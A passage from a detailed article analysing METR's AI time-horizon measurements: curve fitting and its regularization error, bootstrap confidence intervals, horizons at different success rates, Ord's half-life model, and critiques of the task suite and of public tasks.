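The β² term is a form of regularization, a penalty added to keep fitted numbers from becoming extreme. METR had set C to 10, low enough for the penalty to matter. Because a steeper curve has a larger β and therefore a larger penalty, the software chose a curve slightly flatter than the best fit. METR later called this a mistake and said there was no good reason to push slopes towards zero.

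Flattening a curve generally moves its 50% point. The fit still has to match the success rates on the tasks in the suite, so the curve pivots around the task lengths where most of the evidence is. These lengths are shorter than the horizon for a strong model and longer for a weak one.

As a simplified example, suppose nearly all the evidence about a strong model comes from 15-minute tasks, which it passes 77% of the time. With a slope of 0.86, its horizon is 60 minutes. If the slope falls by a tenth, to 0.77, and the curve still passes through 77% at 15 minutes, the chance of success falls to 50% more slowly as tasks get longer, so the horizon rises to 70 minutes.

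Now suppose the evidence about a weak model comes from four-hour tasks, which it passes 23% of the time. With a slope of 0.86, its horizon is also 60 minutes. With the flatter slope, the horizon falls to 51 minutes, because the curve reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

The penalty therefore raised the horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak ones, and had less effect on models in between. Correcting it reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The correction also generally raised the 80% horizons, because a steeper curve stays high for longer before it falls. METR fixed the mistake by increasing C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible, instead of removing the term from its code.

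Kwa and colleagues ran a check in the original paper that might have caught the problem. They varied the strength of the regularization and the weighting of the tasks, and found that the long-run trend was not sensitive to either. But at the time, the best model had a horizon of under two hours, and the suite had many longer tasks. METR says its results are becoming more sensitive to such choices as models approach the upper end of the suite.

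### Why easy tasks affect long horizons

Even without the penalty, AI models' occasional failures on very short tasks still make the curves too flat. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on these tasks, and the log-likelihood falls steeply when a very confident prediction is wrong, so these failures have a large effect on the fit.

Before weighting, a failed run reduces the log-likelihood by 0.69 if the curve gives the agent a 50% chance on the task, and by 6.9 if the curve gives it a 99.9% chance. METR gives the example of a group of tasks with a predicted success rate of 99.9% and an actual rate of 90%. These tasks reduce the log-likelihood about as much as tasks with a predicted rate of 50%.

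A flatter curve avoids much of this loss because it makes less confident predictions about easy tasks. But flattening the curve also moves its 50% point, just as the regularization mistake did. Consistent failures on many tasks well beyond a model's horizon would keep the curve steep. TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so little keeps the curve steep for a model with a 12-hour horizon.

To measure this effect on Claude Opus 4.6, METR counted every run on a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success and fitted the curve again. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. These figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9.

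Oddly, Claude Opus 4.6 would have had a shorter 50% horizon if it had been better at easy tasks. The effect was substantial only for this model, whose horizon was closest to the longest tasks in the suite, but it could affect any later model that METR measures on tasks that are too short for it.

Leaving out all the SWAA questions, which are the shortest, changed horizons by less than 10%. This suggests that most of the effect comes from HCAST tasks of one to 15 minutes. Some of those tasks may also be harder than is typical for their recorded lengths, and failures on them would flatten the curve in the same way.

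### Other curves

In its March 2026 post, METR tried several other ways of predicting success from task length to see how much results could differ between reasonable methods. It warned that it had not spent much time on each, so some might contain mistakes.

| Method | How it differs from METR's standard fit |
|---|---|
| Fixed slope | Uses one value of β for all models, chosen to fit all their results together |
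| Reliability ceiling | Multiplies every predicted chance by 0.995, so that even the easiest task has some risk of failure |
| Beta-binomial | Adds the reliability ceiling and lets a model's real chance on each task vary around the predicted one |
| Cauchy | Replaces σ(x) with 1/2 + arctan(x)/π, an S-shaped curve that approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly |
| Weibull | Uses a formula for survival times, with failure at a task in place of death |
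| Least squares | Keeps the logistic or Cauchy curve but minimizes the squared differences between predicted and actual success rates |
| Non-parametric methods | Use no fixed formula, and instead average or smooth the success rates of tasks of similar length |

Most of these methods reduce the influence of failures on easy tasks. The reliability ceiling caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%, so a single failure can reduce the log-likelihood by at most 5.3. In choosing the 99.5% figure, METR had in mind research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts, but said it had not considered the exact value carefully. The Cauchy curve allows for far more failures, predicting about 95% at the value of x where the logistic curve predicts 99.8%.

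Least squares weakens the effect in another way. A predicted success rate of 99.9% and an actual rate of 90% give a squared difference of only about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a predicted rate of 50% on a task the model always fails.

The beta-binomial method partly accounts for the correlation between repeated runs of a task, which the standard fit treats as independent. Runs of the same task tend to have the same result, as GPT-5's did on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon, so eight failures on one task are weaker evidence than eight failures on different tasks.

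The non-parametric methods include a rolling average of the success rate on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length, and a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. These methods assume less about the curve's shape but need more data. Two of them don't require the success rate to fall as tasks get longer, so a few easy long tasks can make the curve rise again.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the highest 50% horizon from these methods was about 1.5 times the lowest, and the highest 80% horizon was about twice the lowest. Other models generally varied less. METR published some of the results with its correction for noise in the task lengths, along with the size of the correction, so readers can calculate the uncorrected values. The fixed slope gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. The reliability ceiling and the Weibull formula both give a little over 11 hours,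 close to the standard fit's 12 hours.

A factor of 1.5 is small compared with METR's confidence interval for the same model, which runs from 5 to 66 hours. But most of the changes METR tried lower the 50% horizons of recent models. Reasonable alternative curves reduce them by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. If the choice of curve only added random error, some methods would probably give much more than 12 hours. The standard fit's 50% horizons for the strongest models are therefore probably too high, as well as uncertain.

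METR compared how well the methods predict results that they have not seen, using a procedure called leave-one-family-out cross-validation. The steps are:

1. Choose a model and a task family, and remove all the model's runs on that family.
2. Fit the curve to the remaining runs.
3. Use the curve to predict the model's success rate on each task in the removed family.
4. Measure the error, both as a squared difference and by the likelihood of the actual results.
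5. Repeat for every family and every model, and combine the errors using the same family weights as in the main fit.

METR removed whole families because tasks in the same family can be very similar. If it had removed one crossword task at a time, the remaining crossword tasks would have revealed much of the answer.

The fixed slope had the lowest error on both measures. METR arrived at this method by trying a penalty that pulled each model's slope towards the average of all models, instead of towards zero as the old penalty did. The predictions kept improving as METR increased the pull, so it gave every model the same slope. The standard logistic fit, the Weibull formula, the reliability ceiling and one of the non-parametric methods had higher errors that were about equal to one another. METR concludes that the noise added by estimating a separate slope for each model outweighs the benefit.

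This is a good reason to prefer the fixed slope, and therefore a horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 closer to 8 hours than to 12. But a fixed slope has drawbacks. Each model's horizon would again depend partly on the other models' results, as in IRT. Every model's 80% horizon would also be the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so METR could no longer show that one model is more reliable than another with the same 50% horizon.

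Subtracting several of these reductions from the same horizon would also be a mistake. Noise in the task lengths tends to flatten a model's curve, so correcting for noise and fixing the slope partly solve the same problem. METR's noise correction cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36% with the standard fit but by only 6% with the fixed slope.

Cross-validation also can't show which curve is right for tasks longer than those in the suite, because every task family it holds out comes from that suite, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours. It scores a method on its predictions across all lengths, including the many short tasks that strong models nearly always pass. A method could therefore score well and still put the 50% point of a very strong model in the wrong place.

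## What the confidence intervals cover

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each horizon, and many are wide. In January 2026, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480 minutes. The interval shows how much the estimate could have differed if METR had used other tasks of the same kind, or if the model's attempts had gone better or worse by chance.

### The bootstrap

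Ideally, METR would measure the model on many suites and see how much the horizon varied. It has only one suite, so it uses a bootstrap, a standard method of drawing random samples from the existing data and repeating the calculation on each. METR draws with replacement, so a sample can include some items several times and leave others out.

METR does this separately for each model:

1. Draw task families at random from the suite, with replacement.
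2. Within each of those families, draw tasks with replacement.
3. For each of those tasks, draw with replacement from the model's recorded attempts, of which there are usually about eight.
4. Recompute the task weights, fit the curve again and record the horizon.
5. Repeat. Kwa and colleagues drew 10,000 samples. The 95% interval is the range that remains after dropping the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the horizons.

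METR's code did not always recompute the weights. Adding that step was issue 8 in the pull-request test.

Drawing whole families makes the interval wider. For example, suppose a suite has three families (crosswords, bug fixing and data cleaning), each with four one-hour tasks, and a model attempts each task eight times, for 96 attempts in all. It passes every attempt at the crosswords and fails every attempt at data cleaning. In bug fixing, it always passes two tasks and always fails the other two. Because all the tasks have the same length, there is no curve to fit, and the result is a success rate of 50%.

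| What the researcher redraws | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| The 96 attempts, as if they were unrelated | about 40% to 60% |
| The 12 tasks | 25% to 75% |
| The 3 families | 0% to 100% |

The model gets the same result every time it repeats a task, so the 96 attempts contain no more information than 12 would. The 12 tasks aren't 12 independent pieces of evidence either, because most of the results depend on the family. If the researcher redraws the three families, there is a 1 in 27 chance (3.7%) of drawing crosswords three times, which gives a success rate of 100%, and the same chance of drawing data cleaning three times, which gives 0%. Both chances are greater than the 2.5% that the interval drops at each end, so the interval runs from 0% to 100%.

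The narrowest interval is appropriate for predicting how the model would do on another round of attempts at the same 12 tasks. The widest is appropriate for estimating how it would do on one-hour tasks in general, because the evidence comes from only three kinds of work. METR wants to know about tasks in general. Its suite has about 80 families, so its intervals are much narrower than the one in the toy example, but those families have to cover everything from one-second questions to 30-hour projects.

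METR's results show that little of the uncertainty comes from the attempts. When METR moved its evaluations from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran o3 on the TH1.1 tasks in both. The horizons were 116 and 119 minutes, although each interval extended from just over 70 minutes to more than 190.

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results, often a factor of two in either direction. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of the five RE-Bench tasks. METR found no sign that the model had memorized them, and suspects that the drop is noise from using so few tasks.

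### Why the upper bound stretches

The lower bound of a horizon is usually about half the estimate, but the upper bound is much further from the estimate for the strongest models. The first five rows of this table come from January 2026, before METR corrected its regularization mistake. The last row, which Cotra reported in March, is from after the correction.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower bound | Upper bound ÷ estimate |
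|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 2.3 | 5.5 |

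To put an upper bound on a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours, so it has few such tasks for a model with a 12-hour horizon. Some bootstrap samples will omit most of the long tasks the model fails and include several copies of the ones it passes. In those samples the curve falls very slowly and may not reach 50% until well past the longest task.

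The formula for the curve makes this worse. If a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks and its curve has a slope of 0.6, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon is about 10 hours. The horizon falls to 5.7 hours in a sample where the slope is 0.8 and rises to 32 hours in one where the slope is 0.4. The same size of change in slope can therefore lower the horizon by about 4 hours or raise it by 22.

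Adding longer tasks to the suite brings the upper bound down. On the original suite, which had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes and an upper bound of 1,268 minutes, or about 21 hours. METR said this upper bound was probably noise from limited data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. On the larger suite, the upper bound fell to about 12 hours while the horizon estimate rose slightly, which supported that view. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and the bootstrap treats its estimated completion times for the other 26 as exact.

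By May 2026, TH1.1 also had too few long tasks. METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and considers anything longer unreliable on the current suite. The lower bound is still meaningful because the suite has plenty of shorter tasks to show that the model can do them. The upper bound and the central estimate depend mainly on the shape of the curve beyond METR's longest tasks.

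### Comparing two models

The uncertainties in different models' horizons are correlated because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models complete, and this is only partly because every model does better on short tasks. If METR had chosen easier tasks, nearly every model would have had a longer horizon.

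Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon, because the choice of tasks can shift all the horizons together. Suppose one model has a horizon of one hour and a later one has a horizon of two hours. If METR had drawn an easier suite that doubled both, the later model's horizon would still be twice as long, and the trend line on METR's logarithmic chart would move up without getting steeper. Kwa and colleagues' interval for the doubling time was only about 19% either side of the estimate.

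The errors cancel only if the choice of tasks affects all the models by a similar proportion. A poor choice of eight-hour tasks would distort Claude Opus 4.6's horizon but have almost no effect on GPT-2's, which depends on questions that take people a few seconds. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Changes like these make the trend steeper, so the slope also depends on the tasks, though it is more reliable than the individual horizons.

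Overlapping intervals do not show that two models are equal, though readers of the chart often treat them that way. METR draws its bootstrap samples separately for each model, and each interval includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which the two models share. Suppose a second model in the toy suite passes everything the first one passes and also a third bug-fixing task. Its interval would also run from 0% to 100%, yet it would do at least as well as the first model in every sample that used the same tasks for both.

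A better method is to compare the two sets of results task by task. METR did this when it checked whether switching its software from Vivaria to Inspect had affected the results on the original suite. GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes (4.2 to 18.1) in Vivaria and 6 minutes (2.8 to 12.4) in Inspect, and o3 had 94 minutes (49 to 171) and 78 minutes (39 to 150). Both pairs of intervals mostly overlap. But when METR tested whether the average per-task difference in score was zero, it found that both models had done significantly better in Vivaria.

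When two models' confidence intervals overlap, a reader can't tell from the intervals alone whether the models differ. GPT-5's interval overlaps with Claude Opus 4.5's, for example, so the gap between 214 and 320 minutes may not be real. METR publishes its data and analysis code, so readers can compare the two models directly.

### What the intervals leave out

The bootstrap only resamples the results METR has, so an error that affects every sample in the same way will not widen the interval.

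One such error is in the human times. METR uses the same length for a task in every sample, however uncertain that length is. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, the intervals widened by 14%. The change is small for such noisy data, probably because the bootstrap already captures some of the noise. A task with a badly wrong length appears in some samples and not in others. A bias in one direction is more serious, since drawing different tasks would not reveal it. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

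METR also fits the same kind of curve to every sample. In a January post on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) acknowledged that a more flexible curve would be better and said it had kept the simple one partly to make the method easy to understand. Other reasonable curves mostly lower the strongest models' horizons, as do corrections for noise in the human times. The known biases therefore suggest that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is in the lower part of its 5- to 66-hour interval, even though most of that interval is above the estimate.

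The intervals also don't account for how well METR drew out the model's abilities. Every bootstrap sample comes from runs with the scaffold and token budget that METR chose. If a different scaffold would have let the model do much better, the whole interval is too low. On the original suite, GPT-4o's horizon was about a third shorter on the Inspect evaluation platform than on Vivaria, although the two platforms gave very similar results for the three models that METR compared on the new suite.

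The bootstrap also assumes that METR's task families are a random sample from some larger population of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian make this explicit in their reanalysis by defining a model's horizon relative to a particular distribution of tasks. METR collected tasks that met its design principles and passed its quality checks, rather than drawing them at random from all software work. It says that the tasks it added in January 2026 probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty from the old ones. One version of GPT-4 had an interval of 4 to 16.1 minutes on the original suite, but its horizon on the new suite was 3.6 minutes. A 95% interval should miss occasionally, but 155 of the new suite's 228 tasks came from the old one (some with changes), so an entirely new suite could have moved the result further.

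The gap between the suite and real work is larger. Resampling the suite's tasks cannot produce one that requires negotiating with a colleague or deciding which project is worth doing. METR could make its intervals very narrow by adding thousands of similar tasks, but the intervals would still apply only to that kind of task.

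## Fifty, eighty or ninety-nine per cent

METR's headline figure uses a 50% success rate, but the same fitted curve gives a horizon for any other rate. An agent's odds of success on a task of length t are (h ÷ t)^β, so the length at which it succeeds with probability p is:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.5, the term in brackets is 1 and t equals h. For the agent in the earlier example, with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.86, the formula gives:

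| Success rate | 1/p − 1 | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 0.25 | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 0.11 | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 0.01 | 17 seconds |

The 17-second figure is unreliable because it depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve. The Cauchy curve, one of the alternatives METR tried, also gives 12 minutes at 80% if h and β stay the same, but less than a trillionth of a second at 99%. The logistic curve gives odd results at 99% too. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of about 0.6, so its 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds, hardly longer than that of an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon.

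METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. It explains on its time-horizon page that it would need many more very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time people on. The result would also be more sensitive to METR's methods and to broken tasks. For example, if one of the 66 SWAA questions in the original suite had a wrong answer key, a perfect model would pass 98.5% of them, and METR could not tell it apart from a model that genuinely fails now and then. Kwa and colleagues say their data are too limited to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence. A 50% horizon is easier to estimate because the tasks near it produce plenty of both passes and failures.

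### Whether the 80% horizon keeps up

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. They concluded that models that sometimes succeed at difficult tasks still can't reliably do moderately long ones. But both horizons grew at nearly the same pace, with the 80% horizon doubling every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207.

Under the formula, the 50% horizon is always 4^(1/β) times the 80% horizon, so the gap depends only on the slope, β. A slope of 1 gives a fourfold gap, and a slope of about 0.77 gives a sixfold gap. The two horizons grow at about the same rate as long as newer models' curves are about as steep as older ones'.

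The curves became flatter in 2025. The table shows METR's estimates on the TH1 suite. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), those for o3 and GPT-5 from the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and those for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder. The last two columns follow from the formula.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Gap | Implied slope |
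|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 times | 1.01 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 times | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 times | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 times | 0.58 |

Between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled, while the 80% horizon grew by about a third. The Decoder concluded that Claude Opus 4.5 mainly excels at longer tasks.

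Some of this widening comes from METR's method. These estimates predate the correction of the regularization mistake, which had made the curves too flat. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 still has a slope of about 0.6, which implies a tenfold gap. METR's correction for noise in the task lengths narrows that model's gap to about sixfold. Counting all its runs on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes narrows it to between fourfold and fivefold.

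Whether the gap is real therefore depends largely on why strong models fail short tasks. If the tasks are faulty or are longer than METR recorded, the gap is mostly an artefact. If the models do make mistakes on easy tasks, a measure of reliability should count those failures.

The 80% horizons in the table are also hard to measure precisely. Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models, and all four 80% horizons fall in that range. If a model's success rate barely changes across that range, small errors can greatly shift the task length at which it crosses 80%.

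At the start of September 2026, METR's page still described the 50% and 80% trends as very similar. That is a fair description of 2019 to early 2025. For the strongest models since then, the uncorrected figures show the 80% horizon growing more slowly than the 50% horizon. METR's corrections remove much of this difference, but possibly not all of it.

### Tasks of the same length

GPT-5 got the same result on every run for about two-thirds of the tasks close to its horizon. If it had a 50% chance of success on each run of those tasks, the results of six runs would have all matched for only about 3% of them.

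Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that across METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs by one model on one task were all passes or all failures. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets would be. The 60% figure is already high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model.

An 80% horizon of 12 minutes therefore doesn't mean that the model has an 80% chance of passing any particular 12-minute task. It may be certain to pass most of them and have no chance on a few. A reanalysis by Moss, which Zhao also cites, allows for these differences between tasks and changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

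### A half-life for AI agents

Ord, who works on AI governance at the University of Oxford, proposed a simpler curve than METR's. It assumes that an agent has the same risk of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. The agent's chance of success on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), the formula for radioactive decay, where the half-life h is the agent's 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

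This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both. Ord suggests that long tasks are chains of steps in which failing any one step fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The two curves differ most on long tasks. For an agent with a horizon of 60 minutes, they predict:

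| Task length | METR's curve, β = 0.86 | Half-life model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

Ord drew the half-life curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well overall as METR's curve, better for some agents and worse for others. The half-life curve needs only one fitted number per agent instead of two, which is a point in its favor. But Ord compared the curves by eye and called for a formal statistical test.

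The 80% horizons provide a rough test of the half-life model, which predicts that they are always 32% of the 50% horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that gives 19 minutes, against METR's estimate of 15, a difference Ord reasonably considered within the margin of error. For GPT-5 it gives 44 minutes, against 25, and for Claude Opus 4.5 it gives 93, against 27. METR's figures come from its own logistic fits, so the comparison favors METR's curve. But the alternative curves METR tried at most doubled the 80% horizons of recent models, and doubling Claude Opus 4.5's would give 54 minutes, still well below 93. The half-life model fits the models of early 2025 tolerably well but not the later ones.

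Ord has since dropped it. Zhao quotes a 2026 article in which Ord concludes that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on." On this view, an agent that has not failed in the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second.

Zhao argues that the curve can't show this, because it combines tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half the tasks and 15 minutes on the other half. Its average success rate is 45% on one-hour tasks, 36% on two-hour tasks and 25% on four-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 45% at one hour would give only 20% at two hours and 4% at four. The average failure rate seems to fall, although it is constant within every task, because almost all the longer tasks that the agent passes are from the easy half. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proves that any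 logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could arise this way.

Repeated runs provide a better test of whether the failure rate is constant. If it is, passing a 15-minute task four times in a row is as likely as passing a one-hour task once. The length at which an agent passes four runs out of four half the time should therefore be a quarter of its 50% horizon. This holds even if some tasks are harder than others, provided the spread of difficulty is the same at every length. Merlet Echavarría, whose results Zhao cites, found that the 50% horizon was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times this length.

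Taken literally, this means the risk of failure rises as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's later conclusion. Zhao's analysis of five leading models on TH1 also suggests a rising risk, but on TH1.1 the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. A more mundane explanation for the result is that human time is a loose measure of how hard a task is for AI. Zhao says that distinguishing between the two explanations would take experiments with the same task at several lengths.

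Transcripts of failed runs give some direct evidence about recovery from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read them and found that an early GPT-4 model failed by repeating unsuccessful actions in 12 of 31 cases, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. The most common problem for o1 was giving up too early, in 16 cases. The failures came from different tasks, and o1's were harder, but an agent that changes its approach after an error doesn't fit well with a model in which any error causes failure.

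### Is half the time good enough?

When METR put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, many commentators were alarmed. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that 50% success is a low bar and that reliability has been the key problem with generative AI. He also answered some people's worry that the model had "broken" the graph by exhausting METR's tasks, saying that plenty of headroom remains at 80% success, and more at 95%.

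This is right about the 80% horizon. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 16-hour 50% horizon has an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half, well within the range of METR's tasks.

A model that fails half the time can still be useful if its work is quick to check. Suppose a person gives a task to an agent, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent has failed. This saves time on average whenever checking takes less than p times as long as doing the task by hand, where p is the agent's success rate. For a two-hour task at a 50% success rate, the check has to take less than an hour, which is often realistic.

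That calculation assumes that the person catches every mistake. METR uses a program to check whether each run succeeded, but most users have no such program. The calculation also uses the two hours a newcomer would need. Someone who knows the code and could do the work in 20 minutes saves time only if checking takes less than ten.

Retrying helps less than it would if failures were random, because a model often fails the same tasks every time. Suppose a model always passes a third of the tasks, never passes another third and has an even chance on the rest, roughly as GPT-5 does near its horizon. It would pass 50% of the tasks with one attempt at each, 62.5% with three, and at most 67% with any number. If it had an even chance on every task, it would pass 87.5% with three attempts. The same consistency helps a user who learns which tasks the model can do, because the model is far more reliable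 on those than its 50% horizon suggests.

The other common defense of the 50% figure is that the trend matters more than the threshold. Marcus and Witkin accept that the 80% chart has much the same shape, but they object to how much people read into the level of the 50% chart. If horizons at every success rate grow at the same pace, requiring more reliability only delays each milestone. Ord calculated the delays for the half-life model with a doubling time of seven months. Compared with the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year later, and the 99% horizon about four years later. Each further nine (99.9%, 99.99% and so on) adds two more years.

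These delays would grow if the curves kept getting flatter. The defense also depends on the tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research work has grown much more slowly than METR's chart suggests. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. But METR calculates both from the same two fitted numbers for each model, so their agreement is weak evidence about 99%, where a model's rare failures on easy tasks matter most. Marcus points out that there are no data at that level.

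## The mix of tasks and the 2026 revision

METR's tasks cluster at certain lengths. The original suite, TH1, has a gap in length between the SWAA questions and the HCAST tasks, and it has few long tasks. Its 14 tasks of eight hours or more are the seven RE-Bench problems and seven HCAST tasks.

The tasks are also spread unevenly across subjects. The 66 SWAA questions come from only five families. Three are multiple choice and ask which file has a certain property, which team at a company should investigate an alert, or how to handle a request. The other two ask for a missing word of code or simple arithmetic. METR gives tasks in larger families less weight, so these questions make up 39% of the tasks but about a fifth of the total weight.

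HCAST's 97 tasks belong to 46 families in cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. RE-Bench has a narrower set of seven problems. According to Kwa and colleagues, the goal in each is to get the best possible result on a numerical measure, such as the running time of a training script, the prediction error of a small language model, or how often a chatbot built on GPT-2 beats its rivals.

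### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

During 2025, the horizons of the best models climbed from about one hour to nearly five. Shashwat Goel, whose critique The Decoder recommended when it reported on Claude Opus 4.5, counted the TH1 tasks that take between one and four hours and found only 14. (The Decoder itself wrote that the whole test covers 14 samples, which is wrong.)

Goel's larger worry is that the topics of these tasks are public, because METR's paper on HCAST describes each one. Most of the tasks between an hour and a half and three and a half hours long are machine-learning engineering or "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a computer system to find hidden text. A company that wanted a longer horizon could generate similar tasks, or buy them from a data vendor, and train its model on them. Goel does not accuse any company of doing this, but companies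 already train their models on these skills for commercial reasons, as OpenAI has said it does for its Codex models. The chart may therefore show progress where companies are trying hardest, which is a poor guide to progress elsewhere.

Goel uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet to show how much a few tasks can affect a horizon. The model passed about 60% of its runs on tasks of one to two hours, yet METR gave it a 50% horizon of only 59 minutes because it failed every run on tasks of two to four hours. There were only six of these longer tasks, most of them capture-the-flag exercises. Goel suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model on cybersecurity because the skills are dangerous, but offers no direct evidence for this.

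Bad luck on six tasks is enough to explain the result, which supports Goel's point about the sample size but not the one about cybersecurity training. With a 59-minute horizon and the slope of about 1 that METR's figures imply, the curve predicts a success rate of roughly 41% on tasks of one to two hours and 26% on tasks of two to four hours. If the model either always passes or always fails a given task, it would fail all six of the two-to-four-hour tasks about one time in six. Those failures helped to pull the curve down, so the true chance is a little lower, but similar exercises tend to fail together, which raises it a little.

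Goel also argued that the horizon adds little to an ordinary benchmark score. Goel recovered the same exponential trend from each model's overall accuracy on HCAST, the spread of task lengths and a fixed slope of 0.7, without knowing which tasks any model had passed.

Suppose a suite has 16 tasks, each twice as long as the one before, from one second to about nine hours. A model that passes only the 12 shortest has a horizon of about 48 minutes, and a model that passes only the 13 shortest has a horizon of about 97 minutes. Each additional task doubles the horizon, so if new models pass more tasks at a steady rate, the horizon grows exponentially.

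A METR employee, speaking personally, gave much the same explanation of the exponential trend in reply to Goel. METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of length, the models' raw scores have been rising at a roughly steady rate, and models consistently do worse on longer tasks. The logistic curve has little to do with the trend, which was still exponential when the employee replaced the curve with a crude straight line, although some of the fits were very bad.

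Another reader had already tried a method that assumes no curve. For each length on a fine grid (one minute, two minutes and so on), the reader estimated the success rate from tasks of similar length, and kept the length if the data could not rule out a success rate of 50%. The remaining lengths formed a 95% confidence set for the model's horizon. The method does not produce a single best estimate, so the reader plotted the middle of each set. The sets were somewhat wider than METR's intervals, because METR's curve also uses tasks far from the horizon, but the overall trend was similar.

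Goel accepted that the choice of curve probably did not affect the trend, but still considered the match between the subjects of METR's tasks and the companies' priorities the more serious problem. The replies do not resolve that objection, because fitting a different curve to the same tasks does not change the subjects they cover.

The fourteen tasks span two doublings of length, or about seven tasks per doubling. By the logic of the made-up suite, a model that learned to pass one more of them would lengthen its horizon by about 10%, and it would have to learn about seven to double it. This is only a rough guide, because METR weights tasks by family and lets the slope vary. But it suggests that a company would have to improve at a whole category of work, rather than get lucky on a task or two, to change its place on the chart much.

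Finally, Goel doubted that task length predicted success beyond the very short SWAA questions. When a reader refitted the line without those questions, success still fell by about 7.6 percentage points with each doubling of task length, compared with 7.2 points for the whole suite. But length explained only about half of the variation in success rates, down from 83%. Above one minute, then, longer tasks are still harder on average, but length is a much weaker predictor of which tasks a model will pass.

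### Leaving out the public tasks

Some of METR's tasks are public, along with their solutions, though the listings include a request that developers not train on them. In TH1.1, the enlarged suite of January 2026, the public tasks are 1 of the 66 SWAA questions, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. In its March 2026 post on modelling assumptions, METR recalculated every model's horizon without the public tasks.

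Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, some up and some down. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes. The 80% horizons changed more across models, and many recent models did somewhat worse without the public tasks.

To find out why, METR took the public tasks on which the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had not already scored 100%. There were six. Neither model ever passed one of them, a research question from HCAST. These are the other five:

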